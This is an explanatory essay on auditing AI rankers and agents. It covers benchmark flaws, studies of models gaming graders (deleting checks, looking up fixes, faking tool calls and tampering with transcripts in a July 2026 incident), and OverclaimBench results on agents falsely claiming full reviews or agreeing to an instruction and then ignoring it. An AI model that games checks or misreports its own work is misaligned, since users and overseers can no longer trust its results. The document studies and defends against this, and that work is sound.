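Some benchmarks replace the answer key with a language model, which reads two replies to a question and picks the better one. This is pairwise ranking. In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (2024), Xiaosen Zheng and colleagues submitted the same reply to every question. On AlpacaEval 2.0, which compares replies with those of GPT-4 Turbo, it had a length-corrected win rate of 86.5%. On MT-Bench it scored 9.55 out of 10.

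Zheng and colleagues had searched for wording that would mislead the judge, so an ordinary constant reply would not do nearly as well. The judges were also models from 2023. Later findings are mixed. In the résumé audit by Roy and colleagues, attacks reversed only about 4% of the models' decisions. Neither that audit nor the benchmark audits below repeated Zheng and colleagues' test on a current judge, so it is unclear how well a reply optimized this way would work today.

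A benchmark can also reward an empty reply when it doesn't use a judge. *Establishing Best Practices in Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* reports that τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents, counted empty responses as successes. If a benchmark checks only the final state of a database, an agent that does nothing will pass whenever the right outcome is to change nothing, because it leaves the same state as an agent that read the policy and correctly refused the request. Across the benchmarks the paper covers, faults in the tasks or the scoring misstated agents' performance by up to 100% in relative terms.

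### Counting rows and matching totals

Agent benchmarks test models that use tools over many steps, and few involve ranking. Their faults still matter here because an agent asked to review 200 résumés produces the same kind of output, a finished file that a program can check without examining how the agent made it.

Xiao and Cai found a simple example in TheAgentCompany, a benchmark of office tasks. The agent has to correct a file so that it holds valid password records for five users, and contact those whose passwords were invalid. The checking program counts the rows that match a valid record and passes the file if there are exactly five. A file with five copies of one user's valid record passes, although the other four users are missing. The file check is worth two of the task's four points, and the other two depend on whom the agent contacted.

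In another task from the same benchmark, the agent has to tell three managers what their equipment requests cost and whether the budget covers them. The program checks only for the three totals. Replies with the right totals got full marks even when all three budget verdicts were reversed. Changing one total by a dollar cut the final score to 0.25.

The employer could easily make the first mistake. Suppose the agent has to hand in a spreadsheet with a score for each applicant, and a program checks that it has 200 rows with valid names. A spreadsheet that listed one applicant 200 times would pass. Checking that every applicant is listed would catch that, but it wouldn't catch invented scores.

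Xiao and Cai wrote these files and replies themselves to see what the checks would accept, so this test doesn't measure how often agents exploit the faults.

### Exploitable benchmarks and models that exploit them

*Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes BenchJack, a program that automates the same kind of test. BenchJack has a coding agent read a benchmark's code, look for faults, and write an exploit that scores as high as possible without solving the tasks. The exploit had to go through the benchmark's official entry point and use only information and actions available to a model during a normal run.

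BenchJack produced a working exploit for each of ten well-known agent benchmarks and near-perfect scores on all but AgentBench, whose tasks vary more. BenchJack reported 219 flaws in total, most of which affected either a single task or every task in a benchmark. The exploits most often worked because the agent could influence the environment or the output that the grading program relied on.

Patching worked better on some benchmarks than on others. After one round of patches, almost all the original exploits failed, but when BenchJack searched again, the success rate had fallen by more than half on only four benchmarks. On those four, up to three rounds of searching and patching brought the rate below 10%, and on two it fell to zero, though exploits that BenchJack didn't find may remain. On other benchmarks, such as SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of 500 programming tasks, the flaw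 was part of the design and a patch didn't remove it.

Finding out what models did, and not just what they could do, requires records of real runs. Hamin and Edelman (2025) published a review of such records for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing centre. They define evaluation cheating as a model exploiting a gap between what a task is meant to measure and how the evaluator implemented it. CAISI divides it into solution contamination, in which the model finds information that gives the answer away, and grader gaming, in which it satisfies the scoring program without doing the task.

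| Benchmark | Category | Share of runs solved by cheating, at least |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench (security puzzles) | solution contamination | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified | solution contamination | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | grader gaming | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench, CAISI's own version (software attacks) | grader gaming | 4.8% |

On SWE-bench Verified, CAISI found seven solutions that exploited the benchmark in about 2,490 runs by five models. OpenAI's o3 produced two of them by looking up a later version of the code that already contained the fix. o4-mini produced the other five by removing checks or adding code that worked only for the tests. BenchJack's exploit passed nearly every task on the same benchmark. So nearly every task in a benchmark can be exploitable even when exploits account for hardly any of a model's score.

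CAISI found many more attempts to solve tasks in unintended ways than successes, so the low rates of successful cheating understate how often models tried. Every model tried to guess the answer to at least one Cybench puzzle, and none succeeded. Several edited the test files on SWE-bench Verified, which had no effect because the program restores those files before grading. The rate of successful cheating depends on both the model's behaviour and the benchmark's defences, and better models may find more of the gaps in those defences. On Cybench, only o3 and GPT-5, two of the most capable models in the review, found answers online and used them.

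Wang and colleagues cite a much higher rate from METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, which found that o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet exploited the scoring in more than 30% of runs. METR and CAISI both included o3, so the difference must come mostly from the tasks, the instructions, or what each organisation counted. CAISI's figures describe models from 2025 and earlier, so they aren't reliable estimates for current ones.

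CAISI couldn't read every transcript by hand. According to its *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale*, several language models read each transcript together with a list of known tricks, the official score and the intended solution. Each model gave every suspected case a confidence from 1 to 10, and CAISI reported cases with an average of at least 5. People then checked every reported success. This guards against false alarms but not against cases the models missed, so the percentages are lower bounds.

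CAISI acknowledges in *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* that its Cybench instructions had not forbidden models from looking up solutions online. The models that did so may have done nothing wrong, but their scores were still invalid as a measure of hacking skill. CAISI has since prohibited such lookups and restricted internet access.

### Controls that need no model

A tester would find most of the ranking-benchmark faults described here by submitting a few answers produced without judging any candidates. These controls take minutes to write and require no model calls.

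| Control | What the tester submits | What a sound evaluation gives |
|---|---|---|
| Random | the candidates in random order | the score expected by chance |
| Constant | the same score for every candidate | the same as the random control |
| Empty answer | nothing | zero, or the first-stage score if the program fills gaps from that order |
| First stage | the candidates in the order the ranker received them | the score a ranker gets without reading anything |

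The tester can often calculate the random control's expected score. With N candidates, expected recall at k is k/N, and if only one candidate is right, the expected reciprocal rank is (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N)/N. For 200 résumés, expected recall is 2.5% for a shortlist of five, and the expected reciprocal rank is about 0.03. The hit rate can be much higher. If 40 of the 200 applicants would do the job well, a random shortlist of five includes at least one of them 68% of the time, so a 70% hit rate is barely better than chance.

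If a control that gives every candidate the same score beats chance, the order of the test file or the rule for ties favours the right candidates. On the knowledge-graph benchmark, this control would have scored 1, compared with the 0.0007 expected by chance. The tester should run it with the same sorting code as the real rankers, because a separate script might break ties differently.

The empty answer's score measures what the defaults achieve on their own. If it matches the first stage's score, every published result should report the gain over that baseline and the share of answers that were complete. Shuffling the candidates and submitting the empty answer again should reduce the score to chance. If it doesn't, the program must be getting the right order from somewhere other than the input.

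The opposite control is to submit the answer key, which should get full marks. Xiao and Cai did this for a set of 96 tax questions in LegalBench, a collection of legal tasks, and the key scored 92 because the scoring formula could not accept any answer when the right amount was zero. A larger fault was that the scoring program deleted decimal points, so it read $259,487.13 as about 26 million dollars. Real models often gave amounts in dollars and cents, and only eight or nine of each model's 96 answers passed. With both faults corrected, 87 to 91 did. The answer key used whole dollars and never triggered the larger fault, so the test must also include a right answer in a different format.

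A task's instructions can also be faulty. Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Who Guards the Benchmarks?*, had language models compare each task's instructions, reference solution, grading script and software setup. In a benchmark of 102 scientific tasks, they found 12 defects that the benchmark's authors confirmed. One task asked for drugs in a chemical notation while the grading script checked for their ordinary names, so an agent that followed the instructions would fail. Using five models to audit 50 tasks in another benchmark cost less than $15.

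An agent that does nothing would not have exposed the fault in TheAgentCompany's password task. Three of the five records in the file are valid at the start, so an agent that leaves the file unchanged correctly fails the check. Exposing the fault requires a file with duplicates. The equivalent test for a ranking benchmark is a shortlist that names one good candidate five times, which should earn credit for only one candidate.

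## Agents that read some of the files and report a full review

The log of the agent's tool calls usually shows whether it opened the 200 résumés, but the finished spreadsheet doesn't. When the agent opens a file, searches a folder or runs a command, the software around it records the request and the text that came back, which is all the model receives from the files.

### Measuring coverage from the log

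Counting the files that an agent's commands mention would overstate coverage, because a command can list or copy 200 files without displaying what is in them. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, check the returned text instead. Before a run, their program finds every line that occurs in only one file. A file counts as touched if at least one of its unique lines appears in text that a tool returned to the agent. A heading such as "Work experience" doesn't count, since it could have come from any résumé. This gives two measures:

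file coverage = files touched / all files

line coverage = unique lines displayed / all unique lines

Suppose each of the 200 résumés has 50 unique lines. The agent displays the first eight lines of each and opens 20 in full. File coverage is 100%, but the agent has seen only 20 × 50 + 180 × 8 = 2,440 of the 10,000 lines, so line coverage is 24%.

A low figure also needs interpreting. If the agent searches the folder for "forklift" and finds the word in 30 of 200 résumés, the other 170 count as untouched, although the agent has learned that they don't contain the word. That is a sound reason to drop them if a forklift licence is a strict requirement and everyone who holds one would use that word. The tester has to check which searches the agent ran as well as the total.

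The log is reliable only if the agent can't alter it. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a security evaluation. Smyth and colleagues cite METR's finding that at least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts from the incident contained clear evidence of faked tool calls. Some of the agents expected the scoring program to read their transcripts and had tried ways to tamper with those transcripts.

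### Five reviews by twelve models

Smyth and colleagues built these measures into OverclaimBench, which tests whether agents describe their own work truthfully. In each of its five tasks, an agent reviews a set of files and writes a one-page brief. The researchers planted defects in the files, such as stored card numbers or a wrong step in a proof.

| Task | Files | Tokens | Planted defects |
|---|---|---|---|
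| Security audit of a billing service | 100 | 17,000 | 4 |
| Review of a cloud infrastructure | 100 | 54,000 | 1 |
| Release check of a payments service | 221 | 100,000 | 4 |
| Plan for a software team's next sprint | 519 | 133,000 | 3 |
| Review of mathematical proofs | 240 | 381,000 | 3 |

The proofs fill 76% of the smallest context window among the proprietary models, and the other sets fill 27% or less, so those models had room for every file. Eight proprietary models ran in their makers' own command-line programs, and four open-weight models ran in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Each model did each task 20 times, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three code tasks, which left 1,140 runs in total.

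The prompts put no pressure on the agents and asked them to say how they had scoped the review. An agent could search selectively as long as it said so. Smyth and colleagues sorted the runs into four groups. If the agent touched every file, the program recorded that without using a model. For the rest, Claude Opus 4.8 read the agent's report alongside the list of untouched files and decided whether the report disclosed the gap, left it out, or claimed a full review. The term "misleading" covers the last two groups.

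| Model | Touched every file | Admitted the gap | Left it out | Claimed a full review | Misleading share of incomplete runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25 | 13 | 14 | 48 | 83% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 39 | 25 | 0 | 36 | 59% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 47 | 13 | 1 | 39 | 75% |
| Grok 4.6 | 18 | 20 | 54 | 8 | 76% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 22 | 3 | 31 | 44 | 96% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 18 | 8 | 46 | 28 | 90% |
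| GPT-5.6 Sol | 41 | 3 | 22 | 34 | 95% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (40 runs) | 0 | 6 | 12 | 22 | 85% |
| GLM-5.3 | 40 | 21 | 8 | 31 | 65% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 40 | 20 | 5 | 35 | 67% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 33 | 10 | 15 | 42 | 85% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 43 | 10 | 5 | 42 | 82% |
| All runs | 366 | 152 | 213 | 409 | 80% |

In 774 runs (67.9%), the agent left at least one file untouched, where displaying a single line counted as touching a file. Of those runs, 80.4% produced a misleading report. In the most extreme published example, a proof review, Claude Sonnet 5 touched one of 240 files and reported that it had read all 240 in full. In a release check, Claude Opus 5 touched 175 of 221 files and wrote that it had read all 221, "not a sample".

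Some omissions are easier to defend. In a security audit, GPT-5.6 Terra touched 75 of 100 files and listed the areas it had covered without claiming to have read everything. A reader could take that as a fair statement of scope. Even if omissions aren't counted, 52.8% of incomplete runs made an explicit false claim. Excluding omissions also changes how the models compare, because Grok 4.6 made few false claims but often didn't mention the files it hadn't read.

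A user sees only the report, and 988 of the 1,140 reports mentioned no gap. At most 366 of those 988 (37%) came from an agent that had touched every file. In 17.8% of the runs that touched every file, the agent still displayed less than half of the unique lines. In runs where the agent had read less than a tenth of the material, it claimed a full review about as often as in runs where it had read nearly all of it.

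Smyth and colleagues had the judge repeat each of its 774 verdicts eight times, and all eight agreed in 91% of cases. Most of the disagreements were about whether an agent had claimed a full review or only failed to mention the gap, a distinction that doesn't affect the 80.4% figure. The repetition tests whether the judge is consistent, but not whether it is right.

The choice of tasks is a bigger limitation. There are only five, and the share of files an agent touched depended strongly on the task. The researchers developed the tasks mainly by trying them on Claude Opus, and they used large, nested sets of files partly because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour. The 67.9% figure therefore applies to demanding reviews, and an agent given a dozen files may well read them all.

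### What the incomplete reviews missed

The planted defects show whether the unread files mattered.

| Report | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|
| Agent touched every file | 342 of 1,055 (32.4%) |
| Left the gap out | 273 of 650 (42.0%) |
| Claimed a full review | 720 of 1,237 (58.2%) |
| Admitted the gap | 367 of 478 (76.8%) |

Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed defects at 1.8 times the rate of agents that touched every file. Agents that admitted a gap missed defects at the highest rate, but they had warned their readers. Many of these admissions came from the proof review, where defects were harder to spot, so the differences in the table partly reflect the difficulty of the task. In a more direct comparison, agents reported 83.2% of the defects whose evidence they had displayed in full and 1.8% of the others.

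Agents had therefore read roughly one in six defects without reporting them. Smyth and colleagues investigated this by giving a model a single faulty proof to approve. In the runs where the model approved it, it restated the wrong step in its correct form without noting the change, and said it had checked the argument line by line. It may have recognised a familiar proof and described that instead of the text it was given. A ranker could do the same with a résumé that resembles a typical warehouse manager's, and a log would still show full coverage.

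### Delegating to subagents

An agent can split a long review among subagents, separate copies that each read some of the files and report back. Smyth and colleagues tested the effect on six models from Anthropic and OpenAI, requiring subagents in 600 runs and prohibiting them in another 600.

| | Subagents prohibited | Subagents required |
|---|---|---|
| Files touched, on average | 86.9% | 97.3% |
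| Unique lines read, on average | 67.0% | 87.3% |
| Planted defects reported | 49.9% | 69.6% |
| Incomplete reviews, of 600 | 342 | 195 |
| Misleading reports among them | 276 (80.7%) | 183 (93.8%) |
| Admitted gaps among them | 66 | 12 |

Delegating to subagents clearly improved the reviews, but it didn't make the agents more honest about incomplete ones, which they almost never admitted to. The risk of a user receiving a misleading report still fell from 46% to 31%, because many more reviews were complete. In the incomplete reviews, the average share of files left untouched also fell, from 23% to 8%.

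The coordinating agent may have no information about those gaps. The measurement counts everything that any subagent read, but the coordinator may see only the subagents' summaries. If a subagent skips ten files and reports that it read them all, the coordinator's false claim could be an honest mistake. According to Smyth and colleagues, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 (the safety report published with the model) says that the model can pass on subagents' claims without verifying them.

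### Telling an agent to open each file

The agents in OverclaimBench could choose how to read the files, whereas *The Compliance Gap* (Shin, 2026), a single-author preprint, tests whether agents follow an instruction about method. In one task from its benchmark, BS-Bench, the agent is supposed to open 50 files one at a time but also has a tool that handles them in a batch. Shin ran six models, all now old, including Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash. In the default condition, no model opened any files individually in any of the 60 sessions. Claude Sonnet 4 agreed to open them individually in all ten of its sessions, then used the batch tool every time.

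This result depends heavily on the prompt's wording. Shin summarises the default request as "check these files", which leaves it unclear how firmly those prompts asked for individual reading. When the prompt said not to read in batches, four of the six models opened between 90% and 100% of the files individually, while Llama 3.3 70B opened 10% and GPT-4o opened none. Three models also opened every file individually when the prompt mentioned a deadline the next day, which is odd if they use the batch tool to save effort. In another experiment, the agents complied in all 30 sessions after the user corrected them once.

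Removing the batch tools raised the average share of files opened individually from 0% to 74.7%, but across only three models. Two reached 100%, and Llama reached 24%. Since Llama had no batch tool, it presumably left about three quarters of the files unopened. The other two seem to have failed to open files individually only because they had batch tools.

A batch call may read every file. If it returns all 50 texts, the agent has disobeyed the instruction about method but has full coverage. If it returns only a summary, coverage depends on what the tool did. Shin also compared an honest batch tool with a deceptive one, and the models used both about equally often. So 0% compliance in BS-Bench does not mean 0% coverage, and the two benchmarks' percentages measure different things.

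### Whether the text gives it away

Shin argues that nobody can detect this failure from an agent's text, however good the reader. His proof defines a residual,

D = B − E[B | Y],

where B is what the agent did, Y is what it wrote, and E[B | Y] is the best prediction of B from Y. He then shows that the text can't recover D. But D is by definition what remains after the text has been used to predict as much as possible, so the result is close to circular. It also assumes that D is statistically independent of the text, which doesn't follow from the definition.

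The proof rules out little. Suppose, for example, that 90% of reports that quote a detail from each file come from agents that read every file, compared with 20% of vague reports. The text of a report is then strong evidence of whether the agent read them all. The proof shows only that a reader can't tell which of the vague reports belong to the 20%.

Shin's experiment with human readers also does not establish the claim. Nine non-expert raters classified 29 pairs of sessions from the text alone, and their majority vote recognised none of the 15 sessions in which the agent had complied. They agreed with each other only slightly more than expected by chance. Language models given the same task were right 40% to 53% of the time on average, compared with 33% for guessing among the three categories, so the text contained some useful information. The raters may have missed all 15 sessions because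 they shared a wrong idea of what an honest report looks like.

In OverclaimBench, agents hardly ever reported a planted defect unless they had fully displayed the evidence for it, so a specific, correct detail from a file is good evidence that the agent saw that part of it. A shortlist gives such details only for the winners, so the employer needs the log to tell whether the agent saw the files of the other 195 applicants.

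### Agents that stop once an answer looks good enough

An agent can also check a single candidate incompletely. Ko, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied agents that search the web for an answer meeting at least three conditions in *When Is Enough Not Enough?*. They use the term "illusory completion" for cases where an agent stops as though the question were settled, even though some condition is unconfirmed or contradicted by what it found.

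To detect this, a language model goes through the agent's transcript and fills in a table with a row for each candidate answer and a column for each condition. Each cell records whether the search results confirm the condition, refute it or leave it open, and whether the agent affirmed it, denied it or never addressed it. Ko and colleagues identify four patterns:

- The agent asserts that a condition holds without evidence.
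- It overlooks evidence against a condition.
- It repeats searches that add nothing and then gives up.
- It stops without ever addressing a condition.

Across 215 questions, between 52% and 95% of the agents' answers had at least one unconfirmed condition. Human checkers agreed with 93% of these classifications. Even Tongyi DeepResearch, the most accurate agent without extra help, left at least one condition unconfirmed in about a third of its correct answers. It may have known some of those facts from training, since the table covers only what the agent retrieved. The agents all ran on open-weight models, most of them fairly small, so these rates probably don't describe the best current systems.

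Showing an agent the table while it worked helped in some cases. With gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, the share of answers with an unconfirmed condition fell from 76.3% to 49.8%, and accuracy rose from 39.1% to 50.7%. The same model maintained the table and later scored the transcripts, so the drop in unconfirmed answers may be overstated, but GPT-5 judged accuracy separately. Forcing the agent to keep searching without the table reduced unconfirmed answers to 52.9% but raised accuracy only to 41.3%. For Tongyi DeepResearch, the table made little difference to unconfirmed answers or accuracy.

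Ko and colleagues also report that the table led agents to explore more candidates, but they measure this per turn. Tongyi DeepResearch went from 0.27 candidates per turn to 0.43 with the table, while its average number of turns fell from 48 to 17. Multiplying the averages gives roughly 13 candidates without the table and 7 with it. The lower total may be fine when a question has one right answer and the agent can confirm it. An employer who wants the best five of 200 needs the agent to consider more candidates in total.

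The evidence closest to shortlisting comes from *CAVEAT* (2026), which has agents buy a product in an online shop designed to steer them, for example with sponsored placements. When agents failed, they had often compared just a few visible options. GPT-5.6 Sol failed in 50 episodes on the hard tasks. In all 50, it stopped at the first of 88 pages of results and bought a product that met the requirements, but the best product was on a later page. Agents often said they had searched enough, whether they succeeded or failed.

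*BABA-Bench* (October 2026) tests agents that handle long cases on behalf of patients, and it covers some models that OverclaimBench did not, including Gemini 3.7 Flash and Muse Spark 1.2. Of 717 final summaries that clearly claimed the case was complete, 233 (32%) came from runs that had not reached every required outcome. Most incomplete runs ended because the agent declared itself finished, and only about a fifth reached the action limit. The agents may have believed that the case was closed, so a false summary isn't necessarily a false account of what the agent did. The 32% is also a share of completion claims, while OverclaimBench's 52.8% is a share of incomplete runs, so the two figures aren't directly comparable.

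### Possible causes

Smyth and colleagues offer two explanations for overclaiming but don't test either. One is that training rewards agents for appearing to succeed. If a grader reads only the final report, an agent that admits it left work unfinished may score worse than one that hides it.

The other explanation is goal misgeneralisation, in which a model learns a goal that matches the intended one in training but departs from it elsewhere. If the training tasks were short, the model may always have done the work it reported, so no grader would have rewarded a false report. "Finish the work" and "report finished work" would then have earned the same rewards, and the difference would only appear once the work became long and tedious. Distinguishing the two explanations would require training records or an experiment that varies what the grader can see.

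Some indirect evidence is consistent with the idea that training rewarded models for appearing to succeed. Smyth and colleagues note that OpenAI attributed false claims by its o3 model to graders that had rewarded attempts that looked successful. OpenAI then trained models on impossible tasks and rewarded them for admitting failure. The later GPT-5.6 models still gave misleading reports in 93.6% of their incomplete reviews. This doesn't prove that the training failed, because there is no untrained version for comparison and the reviews in OverclaimBench, unlike the training tasks, were possible to finish.

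Shin claims to prove that a gap between words and actions is inevitable when training rewards only text. He shows that policies can earn the same text reward even though some behave worse than others. But to conclude that training produces one of the worse policies, he has to assume that it favours agreeable words over doing the promised work, which is the point in dispute.

An agent might also stop too early because it wrongly concludes that it has enough evidence. *DoGBench* (2026) cites a finding from SeekBench that search agents trained with reinforcement learning answered before they had gathered sufficient evidence in 76.5% of runs. This kind of misjudgement could explain why an agent reads only some of the files, but it can't explain why an agent that opened one file would report reading 240.

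According to Smyth and colleagues, developers acknowledge the problem in their own documents. Anthropic's system cards for its Claude 5 models include a score for false completion claims, and OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviours in coding work. Smyth and colleagues don't repeat the developers' rates, but they cite *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, an analysis of 20,574 real coding sessions in which inaccurate self-reports made up 22.6% of the episodes of misaligned behaviour. This shows that overclaiming also happens outside tests, though the figure isn't a rate per session.

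### From reviews to shortlists

None of these studies had an agent shortlist candidates from a folder. OverclaimBench comes closest, because its agents have the same tools as a shortlisting agent would, a similar amount to read, and the same freedom to decide when to stop. At the average length in Du and Liu's data, 200 résumés come to about 243,000 tokens, more than the sprint-planning files and less than the proofs. Agents that skip files in a security audit would probably sometimes skip résumés too.

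The rates are much less likely to carry over. A request for the best five of 200 applicants implies more clearly than a request for a one-page brief that the agent should look at everything, and résumés come in a flat list that is easy to work through. But a shortlist also gives the agent an obvious place to stop, because five strong applicants already look like a finished answer, whereas an agent looking for defects can't be sure it has found the last one. The shopping agents had a similar stopping point once they found a suitable product.

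An unread résumé is also harder to notice afterwards than an unread source file, because a missed defect may eventually cause a failure that someone traces back to the review, whereas leaving the best applicant off a shortlist causes no visible failure. In the delegation experiment, agents without subagents left 13% of files untouched on average. An agent that randomly skipped 13% of résumés would miss the best applicant 13% of the time. But agents choose what to open, and one that relied on a keyword search would skip the same kind of applicant every time.

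The employer can avoid most of this by having a program send each résumé to the model, so that coverage doesn't depend on the agent's choices. If an agent has to do the reading, the employer should keep its logs and those of any subagents, and search them for lines unique to each résumé. This search takes no model calls and produces a list of the résumés the agent still has to open.

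## Testing with planted candidates, re-judged rejects and internal signals

A log can show what an agent opened, but many rankers leave no useful log. A hiring service may keep its records private. If all 200 résumés go into one long prompt, the model receives every résumé, but nothing records what it did with each one. In these cases, the tester has to change the candidates and see how the shortlist changes.

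Software testers call this approach metamorphic testing. *Not as Sweet by Another Name* (2026), a study of language-model systems that process documents, describes it as a way to test a program when nobody knows the right output. The tester makes related inputs and checks whether the outputs are related as they should be. The employer doesn't know who the best five applicants are, but can check that an outstanding applicant added to the pile makes the shortlist, that a favourite drops off it if their résumé becomes mediocre, and that two identical résumés rank side by side.

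### Planting a candidate

1. Write a résumé that is clearly better than any in the pile by the advertisement's own criteria.
2. Pick a rejected applicant at random and put the planted résumé in that applicant's place, under the same file name.
3. Run the ranker as usual and record whether the plant makes the shortlist.
4. Repeat in a fresh run with a new random place.

Replacing a rejected candidate's file with a stronger one directly tests whether a low-ranked file would have risen with better content, as faithful scoring requires. Each replacement leaves out a real applicant, so these tests should be run separately from the ranking that decides who gets an interview.

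The plant's position has to be random because a ranker that reads only the first 50 files will always find a plant at position 10 and never one at position 190. Random placement also gives a baseline. By the exposure formula of Bito and colleagues, a ranker that picks k of N candidates without judging any of them shortlists the plant with probability k/N, here 5/200 or 2.5%. Each run should use only one plant so that plants don't compete with each other for the five shortlist spots.

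In the closest published test, Roy and colleagues moved the strongest of four résumés through every position. With only four résumés, there is little reason to skip any, so the test measures the effect of order much better than it measures whether every résumé was judged.

A planted candidate needs checking before use. Smyth and colleagues checked the defects they planted in OverclaimBench by giving a model only the relevant files. The model had to report each defect, and had to stop reporting it once it was repaired. If the evidence was spread over several files, the model had to report the defect only when it had all of them. Similarly, a ranker should place a planted résumé above the current top candidates in a small comparison, and should stop doing so once the decisive qualifications are removed.

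### How many plants

Suppose the ranker skips a fraction f of the files and always shortlists a plant that it reads. Each randomly placed plant then has probability 1 − f of being read. The ranker finds all of m plants in separate runs with probability (1 − f)^m, so the chance of at least one miss is

1 − (1 − f)^m.

For a 95% chance of exposing a ranker that skips a fraction f of the files, the number of plants m must be at least ln 0.05 / ln(1 − f). That is 11 plants if the ranker skips 25% of the files, 29 if it skips 10%, and 59 if it skips 5%.

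By the same formula, a few successes prove little. An agent that reads only half the files still finds a single planted candidate half the time. If an agent finds the plant in 29 out of 29 runs, the tester can be 95% confident that it skips less than about 10% of the files, which could still be almost 20 of the 200 résumés. More runs needn't cost much. The paper tournament by Jung and colleagues cost about seven cents per query for 151 abstracts, so 59 runs of that size would cost about four dollars.

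The calculation covers only files that the ranker treats like the plant. If an agent searches for "warehouse" and opens the 30 files that contain the word, it will find every plant with that word, and the test will appear to show full coverage even though the agent never opened the other 170 files. The plants should therefore vary in wording, and some should describe the right experience without the obvious keywords.

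### Misses that aren't skips

A ranker can also read a plant and misjudge it. In OverclaimBench, agents reported 83.2% of the defects whose evidence they had displayed in full, and 1.8% of the others. If r is the share of plants that the ranker read, and the same rates apply, the expected hit rate is

hit rate = 0.832r + 0.018(1 − r).

Solving for r gives

r = (hit rate − 0.018) / (0.832 − 0.018).

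A hit rate of 60% therefore implies that the ranker read about 71.5% of the planted candidates. If the 60% came from 30 hits in 50 runs, the 95% range for that share is roughly 55% to 88% from sampling error alone.

The same rates show how much one result should change the tester's mind. Suppose the tester starts with a 20% suspicion that the ranker didn't read the plant. After a miss, the probability is

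(0.2 × 0.982) / (0.2 × 0.982 + 0.8 × 0.168) = 0.59.

After a hit, the probability that the ranker didn't read that file falls from 20% to about 0.5%. A hit is therefore strong evidence that the ranker read the file, while a miss leaves it fairly uncertain whether it did.

If a ranker that reads every file still misses about one planted candidate in six, a single miss no longer shows that a ranker skipped files. The tester has to show that the miss rate is higher than one in six, which takes many more runs. The last column below uses a normal approximation and a 5% false-alarm rate.

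| Share of files skipped | Plants for a 95% chance of detection, if the ranker finds every plant it reads | The same, if it finds 83.2% of those it reads |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 11 | about 50 |
| 10% | 29 | about 270 |
| 5% | 59 | about 1,000 |

A tester should therefore use plants that the ranker almost never misjudges.

Smyth and colleagues' delegation experiment gives a rough check on the correction. Agents reported 49.9% of defects without subagents and 69.6% with them. From these rates, the formula gives estimates of 59% and 83% for the share of defects read, while the agents displayed 67% and 87% of the unique lines. It makes sense that the estimates are somewhat lower, because a defect counted as read only if all its lines appeared.

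The correction is unreliable for individual models. Claude Sonnet 5 without subagents reported 27.7% of the defects, from which the formula estimates that it read 32%, although it displayed 57.6% of the lines. Claude Opus 5 with subagents reported 95.7%, which would mean it read 115%. Opus 5 evidently reports more than 83.2% of the defects it reads. The formula's two rates are averages over particular models and five file reviews, and there is no reason to expect the same values for résumés.

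The 1.8% figure is even less likely to apply to shortlists. It includes defects whose evidence the agent had partly displayed, so the rate for defects whose evidence was entirely unread may be even lower. But a shortlist always has five places to fill, so an unread résumé can get one by chance.

To find the right rates for a particular ranker, the tester can measure how often it shortlists a plant when a program guarantees that the model receives the full text, for example by sending each résumé in its own call. Testing the plant on its own isn't enough. A model reported every OverclaimBench defect when it saw only the relevant files, but agents doing full reviews reported 83.2% of the defects they had displayed.

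### Plants that the ranker recognises, and plants that are too easy

A résumé that far outshines 199 others may look like a test. If the model treats it as one, it may read more carefully than usual, and the measured coverage would then be too high. Smyth and colleagues face the same problem. They kept their prompts neutral and asked no questions afterwards, which lowers the risk but doesn't remove it. They point out that if models overclaim more when nothing suggests they are being observed, the true rates are worse than the measured ones.

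A tester can measure how conspicuous a planted résumé is by giving the model the whole pile in a separate session, telling it that one résumé is invented, and asking it to pick which one. A random guess would be right once in 200 tries, so if the model picks the plant a third of the time, the plant needs rewriting. Résumés adapted from those of people who did the job well should be harder to spot than a list of superlatives.

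The other problem is that an easy plant detects only the crudest skipping. If the first line of a résumé says "twenty years managing warehouses", a ranker that reads only first lines will find it. To detect subtler skipping, the tester can take an ordinary résumé and put the one decisive qualification at a random depth. If the ranker finds 90% of the plants with the qualification in the first quarter of the résumé but only 45% of those with it in the last quarter, much of the later text isn't affecting its decisions.

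But subtler plants are also easier to misjudge, so the ranker may leave one out even though it did judge it. A sensible compromise is to begin with easy plants and use harder ones only if the ranker finds the easy ones.

### Replacing a favourite's text

A planted résumé tests whether content can raise a candidate's rank. The opposite test replaces a shortlisted applicant's résumé text with something neutral and checks whether the applicant's rank drops. If an applicant ranked second stays there with a mediocre résumé, the rank must have come from something else, such as the file's position or a score from the first-stage search.

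The neutral text should be a plausible résumé of about the same length from someone in an unrelated occupation, because a blank file might be treated differently. The other candidates should keep their positions and labels. The tester should first repeat the unchanged run a few times to see how often the applicant drops off the shortlist by chance. Replacing a reject's text this way would reveal nothing, since a reject is already off the shortlist.

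With access to the model's probabilities, a tester can get a finer measurement. *The Laws of Context Allocation* (2026) keeps the answer that the model already gave and asks how much less likely that exact answer becomes when one document is missing. In its simplest form, for a shortlist y and a set of candidates C, the measure is

log P(y given C) − log P(y given C without candidate i).

The test takes little compute because the model doesn't have to write a new answer. The remaining documents keep their labels when one is removed, so renumbering doesn't affect the result. For a reject, though, a value near zero could mean either that the model ignored the résumé or that it correctly judged the résumé too weak to matter.

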